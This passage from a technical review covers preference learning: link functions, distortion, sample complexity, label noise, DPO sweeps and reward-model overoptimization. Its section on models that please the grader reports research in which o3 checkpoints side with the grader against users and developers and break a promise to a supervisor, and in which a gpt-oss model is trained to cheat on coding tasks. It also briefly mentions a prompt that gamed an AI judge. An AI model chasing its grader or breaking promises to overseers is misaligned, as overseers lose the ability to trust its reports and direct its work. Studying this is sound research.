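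*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) allows any increasing link function. The comparisons then follow a single-index model, in which the verdict depends on the two responses only through one number, the difference between their scores, which are computed from the policy. Because the comparisons no longer determine the scale of the reward, Kallus fixes how far the policy may move from the reference policy instead of fixing τ.

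An unknown curve cannot stretch the rewards arbitrarily, because the gap between responses A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. A transformation that preserves these sums over a continuous range of gaps can only multiply every gap by a constant. With three or more responses per prompt and enough variety in the gaps, the data therefore determine the reward up to scale and a shift for each prompt.

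The problem nearly disappears when rewards are linear and features are Gaussian. A link function that treats A and B symmetrically affects how many comparisons Hebb's rule needs but not the direction it finds, as with Bradley-Terry noise. Logistic regression finds the same direction.

A flexible link function still assumes a single scale of reward, so it cannot accommodate cycles. It may also have flat stretches, where different rewards give equal chances of winning. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) fits the link function together with the rewards, and recommends ranking items by Borda count because of these flat stretches.

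### What ignoring intensity can cost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how badly a method can serve a population in which each user follows a separate Bradley-Terry model. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest possible average utility to the average utility of the policy it produces. The parameter β multiplies utility gaps in the Bradley-Terry formula, so users with a higher β choose more consistently.

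The problem arises with just two responses, A and B. Let β be 10 and utilities run from 0 to 1. For 5% of users, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. For the others, A is worth 0 and B is worth slightly more than 0.0105. B then wins just over half of the comparisons, so a method that follows the votes picks B. Its average utility is 0.01, compared with 0.05 for A, which is a distortion of 5, or β/2. B wins because the majority's many weak preferences outweigh the minority's few strong ones, and pooled votes do not show who cares more.

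Gölz and colleagues prove that the lowest worst-case distortion any method can achieve is (½ + o(1))·β, where o(1) is a term that becomes negligible. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this minimum. It trains a policy to produce responses that beat a rival policy's responses, without assigning rewards. In the three-way cycle, it would give each response a probability of one third. RLHF and DPO have a distortion of at least (1 − o(1))·β even without a KL constraint. With the constraint, their distortion can grow exponentially in β or be unbounded, depending on which pairs the judges compare.

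In the typical-case model, by contrast, averaging does little harm. With two equally strong teachers at right angles, the student learns t₁ + t₂, which is also the direction of the average reward, so best-of-n on the learned reward does as well for the average user as any linear rule could. Each group gets 71% of the gain it would get from its own reward. If one group cares three times as much and both judge without noise, the best direction is 3t₁ + t₂, but the student still learns t₁ + t₂ and achieves 89% of the best average gain, a distortion of 1.12.

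### Whether slight misspecification causes a jump

Guo claims that any departure from the Bradley-Terry model abruptly raises the number of comparisons needed to rank n items. Each item has its own reward, Δ is the smallest gap between two rewards, and γ is the largest difference between a true win probability and the probability under Bradley-Terry. In the thesis, the number of comparisons grows as n log n/Δ² when γ is zero and as n²/γ², up to logarithmic factors, when it is not. These rates assume randomly sampled pairs and a worst-case departure.

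The proof supports a much weaker claim. In it, the n log n rate holds while γ is below Δ/n, so for a fixed number of items, a small enough departure causes no jump. The threshold approaches zero only as the number of items goes to infinity. Above the threshold, the detailed proof derives a minimum of log n/(4γ²) comparisons and then equates this with n²/γ², which does not follow. The n²/γ² formula also cannot describe a worst case, because it falls a hundredfold as γ rises from 0.01 to 0.1. Any win probabilities within 0.01 of a Bradley-Terry model are also within 0.1 of it, so the worst case cannot become easier as γ grows.

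The upper bound is better supported. Comparing every pair about log n/γ² times is enough to identify each majority that exceeds 50% by at least γ. If preferences on different pairs were unrelated, on the order of n² comparisons would be unavoidable, because each pair would have to be learned separately. But that assumes no common scale at all, which is a far bigger departure than a small γ.

In Guo's simulations, raising γ from 0 to 0.01 increased the number of comparisons from 1,847 to 15,329 with 100 items and from 19,412 to 387,241 with 500. Some small departures can evidently require many more comparisons, but, as Guo notes, measurements at a positive γ cannot establish that the number jumps at zero.

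The number of comparisons needed also depends on what the learner is trying to find. A learner can rank n items by average win rate by comparing each item with about log n/Δ² random opponents, where Δ is now the smallest difference between two win rates. The total is of order n log n/Δ², whatever process produces the outcomes. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) analyses this method of counting wins without assuming any model of the comparisons. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (2016), which lets the learner choose the pairs, finds that assuming a parametric model such as Bradley-Terry saves only a logarithmic factor in the number of comparisons.

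Reward models differ from this setting because the responses they score share features. Pooling the two noiseless teachers gives win probabilities of 0, ½ or 1, which is about as far from the Bradley-Terry model as possible, but the student needed only twice as many comparisons to find the teachers' average.

### What an exact model can absorb

A diverse crowd can be easier to handle than two groups. Suppose a different person judges each pair, and each person's weights are t plus an independent random vector of length ν. In high dimensions, that vector adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation ν to the reward gap, so the crowd is indistinguishable from one noisy teacher who follows Thurstone's model. If the individuals are noiseless, Hebb's rule needs 1 + ν² times as many comparisons as with a single noiseless teacher. At ν = 1, it needs twice as many, and the student eventually learns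 t exactly but still disagrees with each person on 25% of pairs.

The theory can also cover a few distinct groups by tracking the student's overlap with each group's weights. An unknown link function adds no new overlaps.

Cycles require a different teacher, such as a judge who prefers A to B with probability σ(φ(A)·Mφ(B)), where M is a matrix chosen so that swapping A and B reverses the sign of the product. The verdict no longer depends only on the feature difference, and M has about 8.4 million independent entries for 4,096 features, so the natural sample ratio would be n/d² instead of n/d. Solved models of attention layers already handle products of this type, so an analyst could probably still calculate how well a student predicts such a judge's verdicts.

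The calculation could not give the student's overlap with the true reward, because none exists. Someone has to decide how to combine conflicting preferences before anyone can measure the policy's error. In the example with three groups of users, ranking by average reward puts medium-length summaries last, while ranking by win rate puts them first, so a student that learned either ranking perfectly would fail by the other standard.

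## Whether real preference-tuned models show the predicted transitions and declines

Experimenters can create a known teacher for real language models by replacing the human judge with a large "gold" reward model. The student is a smaller reward model trained on the gold model's comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this design with GPT-3 models, which are now old. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with a 6-billion-parameter gold model, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, so the teacher was noiseless. The students had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

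Researchers using this design know the teacher, but the design doesn't give them the covariance of the student's features or the location of the reward within those features. Exact models can therefore predict the shape of a curve in these experiments, but rarely its numerical values.

### How results improve with more comparisons

Gao and colleagues found that students of every size did hardly better than chance until they had about 2,000 comparisons. After that, all of them improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Going through the same comparisons four times did not change the gold score, while four times as many new comparisons raised it substantially, so the limit was the amount of data rather than the number of training steps.

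A linear student of a noiseless teacher has no such threshold, though its learning curve can look as if it had one. Suppose Hebb's rule is learning from features with an effective dimension of 20,000. With 2,000 comparisons, its overlap is 0.24 and it orders 58% of new pairs correctly. If it is equally confident about every pair, its loss is 0.68, against 0.69 for guessing, a difference too small to see on a plot. But Gao and colleagues also saw the threshold in the gold scores after optimization, which is harder to explain this way because an overlap of 0.24 would still give best-of-1,000 a gain of about 0.8 standard deviations.

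Models of feature learning do have a real plateau at the start, before the student aligns with the right direction. That plateau gets longer as the number of inputs grows, but Gao and colleagues found about the same threshold for students whose sizes differed a thousandfold. They note that this contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be an artifact of the set-up.

Newer experiments give little support to a general threshold at 2,000 comparisons. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and students with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A smooth formula fitted the results well from 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

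They derived the formula before they ran the experiment. In their model, every response has an independent Gaussian reward with standard deviation σ, and there are no features. A random share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a policy whose KL divergence from the reference is at most K, the gain in true reward is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from K is the square-root law of the linear Gaussian model with a perfect reward. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the verdicts carry no information about any others. A policy can do no better than pick the top response among the roughly 2pM that are relevant, and the expected maximum of that many Gaussians grows as the square root of the logarithm of their number. Aouad and colleagues also show that comparing every pair among about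 √(2M) responses and scoring each response by its share of wins comes within a constant factor of the bound. Bradley-Terry noise changes the constant but not the form.

The square-root-logarithmic dependence on M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments and fit better than linear or square-root growth in every setting. It held for noisy and noiseless verdicts, and for both best-of-n and tilting. It also implies that the KL budget should grow like ln(pM), so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units of KL.

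The fit is a weaker test of the theory than it appears, because p is unknown. If every comparison is relevant to every prompt, the bound rises by 37% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If only comparisons on the same prompt are relevant, p is 1/1,000 and the bound nearly triples. The theory therefore predicts the shape of the rise but not its size. A linear student whose overlap rose from 0.73 to almost 1 would also gain 37%, but it would gain most of that early and then level off. Linear and square-root growth are easier to rule out, since both imply enormous gains at 300,000 comparisons.

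In the linear Gaussian model, the gain from best-of-n depends only on the overlap, so two students with the same error on fresh comparisons should gain equally from it, whatever their size and training data. Gao and colleagues also tested this prediction and found weak evidence for it.

### Wrong labels

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) also derives a prediction and then tests it. In its theory, prompt embeddings form two clusters on a sphere. "Yes" is the preferred answer in one cluster and "No" in the other, with a share ε of the labels flipped. A linear last layer then trains on these labels for a limited number of steps. If the clusters are compact and far enough apart, the error stays close to zero until ε is within a small distance of one half, and this distance shrinks as √(ln N/N) with N training examples. At ε = ½ the expected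 error is exactly 50%, and around this point it changes almost linearly with ε.

A calculation with Hebb's rule shows how much this prediction depends on the clusters. The table assumes ten comparisons per feature. One column is for Gaussian features and a linear teacher. The other is for two clusters centred at +3 and −3 along one direction, with unit Gaussian variation in every direction.

| Share of labels flipped | Error, Gaussian features | Error, two clusters |
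| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 12% | 0.14% |
| 25% | 21% | 0.17% |
| 40% | 35% | 0.40% |
| 45% | 42% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Clusters leave few near-ties, so a student can tolerate a large error in its weights.

Im and Li fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B to answer whether it would say statements that express either a trait or its opposite. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC (a variant with a hinge loss), flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels, and averaged over ten runs. As more labels were flipped, accuracy changed little at first and then fell roughly linearly towards 50%. The fall began at a higher noise level for "willingness to make acausal trades", where the two groups of embeddings were far apart, than for "desire to remove safety precautions", where they were closer. An instruction-tuned version of the model, which separated the groups more, was also more robust to noise, and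 a 3-billion-parameter model that separated them less was less robust.

These results match the theory and resemble the cluster column more than the Gaussian one. But the task almost guarantees clusters, because the dataset consists of statements for and against a trait and each answer is a single word. When people compare two full answers, the difference in quality is often small, which makes the Gaussian column more relevant. Im and Li cite estimates that more than a quarter of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of such comparisons, are noise.

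There is also evidence that close comparisons are harder to learn. *What Do LLMs Learn First?* (Li, Wang and Zhao, 2026) separates the difficulty of understanding a prompt from the difficulty of telling two responses apart. In DPO training, skills related to understanding the prompt developed early, while those related to ambiguous pairs emerged more gradually. A training schedule that paced the two kinds of difficulty separately matched the full-data baseline with 75% of the comparisons.

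### Several values at once

*On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* (Im and Li, 2024) considers a model that learns K values, each with its own pair of Gaussian clusters along its own direction. The directions are perpendicular, so learning one value doesn't affect how the model learns the others. Each gradient step averages over the whole dataset, so each value gets 1/K of the step. Reward gaps should therefore grow more slowly when there are more values.

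Im and Li tuned Llama-2, an old model, on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 traits of the same kind. As predicted, with more traits the reward gaps grew more slowly on both training and new statements, and accuracy improved more slowly. After Im and Li subtracted what the embeddings had in common, those of different traits were nearly perpendicular.

This confirms a prediction about speed, and one that is close to simple arithmetic. It does not show that a model with more values ends up less accurate. For the final error, the simplified form of their bound is

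2KQ² · exp(−Q^(1/4)/6),

where Q is the number of training examples per cluster. Even for a single value, this falls below 100% only when Q exceeds about 5.6 billion. The dataset has 500 statements per cluster, so the experiment cannot test the bound. The 2025 conference version, *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, presents the theory as a scaling law for value diversity and sample quantity.

The values in these experiments are also compatible, since each statement concerns only one trait. The experiments do not test the harder case, in which two teachers disagree about the same pair.

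### A sweep of DPO's strength parameter

The most explicit report of phase transitions in preference tuning is Pollanen's *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026). Pollanen tuned three older models (Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B) at 13 values of τ, which most DPO papers call β. Each run took 200 steps with four comparisons per step. Pollanen then scored the models on 14 short probes of logic, arithmetic, formatting, sycophancy and negation. A probe's score is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one, adjusted for length, so a positive score means the model favours the correct answer.

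Mistral-7B's average logic score was positive only in a narrow band. The table shows part of the sweep. Its last column is the DPO margin divided by τ, which is the gap in log-ratios between chosen and rejected responses if the margin is defined as usual for DPO.

| τ | Average logic score | DPO margin | Log-ratio gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0005 | −0.40 | 1.4 | 2,800 |
| 0.001 | −0.65 | 3.1 | 3,100 |
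| 0.006 | −0.23 | 6.7 | 1,120 |
| 0.008 | +0.16 | 7.3 | 910 |
| 0.009 | −0.06 | 5.0 | 560 |
| 0.010 | +0.04 | 5.3 | 530 |
| 0.012 | +0.15 | 4.5 | 380 |
| 0.015 | −0.04 | 4.5 | 300 |
| 0.050 | −0.44 | 6.9 | 140 |
| 0.100 | −0.38 | 8.3 | 83 |

Pollanen treats a larger τ as stronger pressure to fit the preferences. In the usual derivation, which Im and Li also follow, a larger τ should instead keep the policy closer to the reference. The last column is consistent with the usual reading, because the models with the smallest τ moved furthest.

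The change of sign in the logic score is weak evidence of a transition. The score averages only three probes. According to Pollanen's breakdown, one was positive at every τ, one was never positive, and the third was positive only at τ = 0.001. So no probe switched from wrong to right inside the band. Mistral-7B answers the most probes correctly at τ = 0.001, where its average score is lowest.

Random variation between runs is also about as large as the effect. At τ = 0.006 the logic score had a standard deviation of about 0.13 across five random seeds, and Pollanen reports that runs with the same τ near the band can give scores with opposite signs. At τ = 0.010 the sweep gave a logic score of +0.04 and a sycophancy score of +1.25, but five runs with the same settings elsewhere in the study averaged +0.29 and −0.75. The sweep is consistent with a broad, smooth hump around τ = 0.01 plus noise.

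Pollanen also tested for hysteresis, meaning that the outcome depends on the path taken to the final τ. Five models trained for 200 steps at τ = 0.01, and another five trained for 200 steps at τ = 0.02 and then 200 steps at τ = 0.01. The second group had a lower average logic score, −0.12 compared with +0.29 (p = 0.03 in a t-test). But it trained for twice as long, so the extra steps may explain the difference. A control group with 400 steps at τ = 0.01 would separate the two explanations. Even a convex problem can show path dependence if training stops before convergence.

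In the exact models, a phase transition is a change that becomes sharper as the problem grows. With random verdicts and 100 features, for example, the chance of a perfect linear fit drops from 98% to 2% as the number of comparisons rises by about 29% of its threshold value. With 4,096 features, the same drop takes a rise of only 4.5%. Pollanen tested a single model size, and neither LLaMA-2-7B nor Qwen-1.5-7B showed the same sign change in logic. Pollanen uses "phase transition" descriptively and does not claim critical exponents or a mechanism.

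The number of comparisons also stayed fixed, so the sweep never crossed any of the thresholds in the sample ratio. A solved model can still have a transition in τ. Suppose there are N equally likely responses with independent Gaussian rewards of standard deviation s. As τ falls, the tilted policy's average reward rises as s²/τ until τ reaches s/√(2 ln N). By then the policy has concentrated on the few best responses, and the reward stops rising. This is the freezing transition of the random energy model, and it produces the same kink as the minimum in the formula of Aouad and colleagues. It does not produce a narrow band in which an ability appears and then vanishes.

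A direct test of the threshold theory would freeze a reward model's features and add comparisons until the fitted weights become finite. None of the experiments here did this.

For LLaMA-2-7B, the DPO margin and the logic score had a correlation of −0.91 across the 13 values of τ in the sweep. This matters even without a transition, because a developer who chose τ to maximize the margin would have ended up with a model that was bad at logic. Both quantities depend on τ, so the correlation does not show that a higher margin causes worse logic.

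### The measured decline

Gao and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to measure overoptimization. As they optimized a policy against the student's reward, the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. With D standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they fitted

gain = D(a − bD) for best-of-n, and gain = D(a − b ln D) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the student and its data. Best-of-n peaks at D = a/(2b), with a gain of a²/(4b). Reinforcement learning peaks at D = exp(a/b − 1). The second formula has an infinite slope at D = 0, so it cannot hold for very small changes to the policy.

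Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different forms on the data. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (a KL of about 6), but then tested it by running best-of-n up to n = 60,000 (a KL of about 10). The new results matched the prediction.

The decline rules out the linear Gaussian model, in which the true reward never falls. Gao and colleagues point out that it also rules out a student whose score is the gold score plus independent Gaussian noise. Later experiments by Halder and Pehlevan and by Khalaf and colleagues also found peaks.

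A small change to the linear model reproduces the best-of-n formula. Let the true reward be s − cs², as in the example where people like moderate caution best, and let the student's linear reward have overlap R with s. Tilting the policy shifts the average of s by √2·R·D and leaves its variance unchanged, so the gain is

√2·R·D − 2cR²·D².

This has the form D(a − bD), and best-of-n gives nearly the same curve. But the model also predicts that the peak has height 1/(4c) whatever the overlap, so more comparisons would only make the policy reach the same peak sooner. Gao and colleagues instead found that more data gave better gold scores and less overoptimization. With more data, a realistic student must also learn how the reward curves, which a linear student cannot do. The quadratic shape alone is weak evidence for any mechanism, since many curves with a single peak look roughly quadratic.

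The reinforcement-learning results also depart from the exact theory, which describes a policy that gets the highest possible reward for its KL. PPO used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the student's reward instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike. A KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at a given KL and had an effect similar to stopping early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on the training settings.

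Optimization can also raise a score without any decline in quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a revised prompt that raised a system's pass rate with an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating the judge's vocabulary, while the system's precision in finding defects stayed the same.

### Repeated rounds

The original experiment did not cover tuning in rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of reward modelling and PPO, building on the open-model set-up of *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 410 million and the students 70 or 160 million. Each round added gold-model comparisons for 1,000 instructions, and most configurations ran with eight random seeds.

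After one round, the gold reward collapsed once the KL passed about 200, and fell below its starting level. In the linear Gaussian model, a perfect reward would give a gain of 20 standard deviations at that KL, so PPO is far from the ideal. In later rounds, the gap between the student's reward and the gold reward narrowed, and the gold reward stayed positive even at high KL. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

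Training the student on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but this also gave it up to four times as much data. The results for students trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons are more informative. These students had no more data than those in the first round, yet their policies did not collapse, so the difference must come from which responses the gold model compared. Theories of coverage predict this effect, but a learning curve that depends only on the number of comparisons does not.

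These successes depended on restarting every round from the original policy. When each round continued from the previous policy instead, training could not recover from early overoptimization, and the average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a mixture of old and new weights did better on average, but the worst runs still did not recover. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's responses.

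The covariance formula for tilting shows why variety among the responses matters. If they are nearly all alike, the covariance between their true and learned rewards is close to zero, so the true reward barely improves, however good the new reward model is.

### Models that learn to please the grader

A model that tries to do what its developers want behaves the same as one that tries to do what its grader rewards, as long as the developers and the grader agree. Training then covers no cases where the two aims call for different behavior, so more training of the same kind cannot tell them apart.

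Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI created the missing contrast by changing what a model believes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), they fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer another, and the other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The difference in behaviour between the copies shows whose preference the model follows. They first checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in most cases, but gave mixed results for a model trained to please users.

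They then applied it to four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, developers and a fictional European law, though the rise was clear in some evaluations and uncertain in others. Behaviour changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

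In one honesty evaluation, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task. When the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and developers who want honesty, an early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% when the preferences were reversed. For a late checkpoint, the rates were 87% and 9%. The gap between the two conditions grew from 0.75 to 4.2 in log-odds, which avoid the distortion in percentages near 0% and 100%.

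In a separate test, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tasks raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

Højmark and colleagues had expected reinforcement learning to increase this tendency, for much the same reason as in the toy model *Physics of RL*, but nobody used that model to calculate the size of these gaps. Four checkpoints are also too few to distinguish a gradual rise from a sudden one. Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations, such as later checkpoints absorbing the documents better, and found none adequate. The graders score the outcomes of tasks, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about rewards learned from comparisons.

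### Predicted, fitted and contradicted

None of these studies used a solved model to calculate a language model's learning curve, or the location of its peak, before measuring it. The successful advance predictions were about the shapes of curves and the directions of effects, and one of them came from extrapolating a fitted formula.

| Status | Result | Qualification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted beforehand | Gain grows as the square root of ln M (Aouad and colleagues) | The size of the rise depends on an unknown p |
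| Predicted beforehand | Accuracy resists label noise, then falls linearly (Im and Li) | One-word answers to clustered statements |
| Predicted beforehand | Reward gaps grow more slowly with more values (Im and Li) | Concerns speed, not final accuracy |
| Predicted beforehand | Best-of-n decline between n = 1,000 and 60,000 (Gao and colleagues) | Extrapolated from earlier data, not derived |
| Direction expected, size not calculated | Fresh comparisons prevent a collapse (Wolf and colleagues) | Small models; requires restarting the policy |
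| Direction expected, size not calculated | Reinforcement learning increases grader-following (Højmark and colleagues) | Mixed across evaluations |
| Fitted afterwards | Both formulas for the gold reward (Gao and colleagues) | A curved true reward gives the best-of-n form |
| Contradicted | Optimization always raises the true reward | Prediction of the linear Gaussian model |
| Contradicted | More comparisons leave the peak's height unchanged | Prediction of a linear student with a curved true reward |
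| Unsettled | A phase transition in τ (Pollanen) | One model size, three logic probes, large variation between runs |
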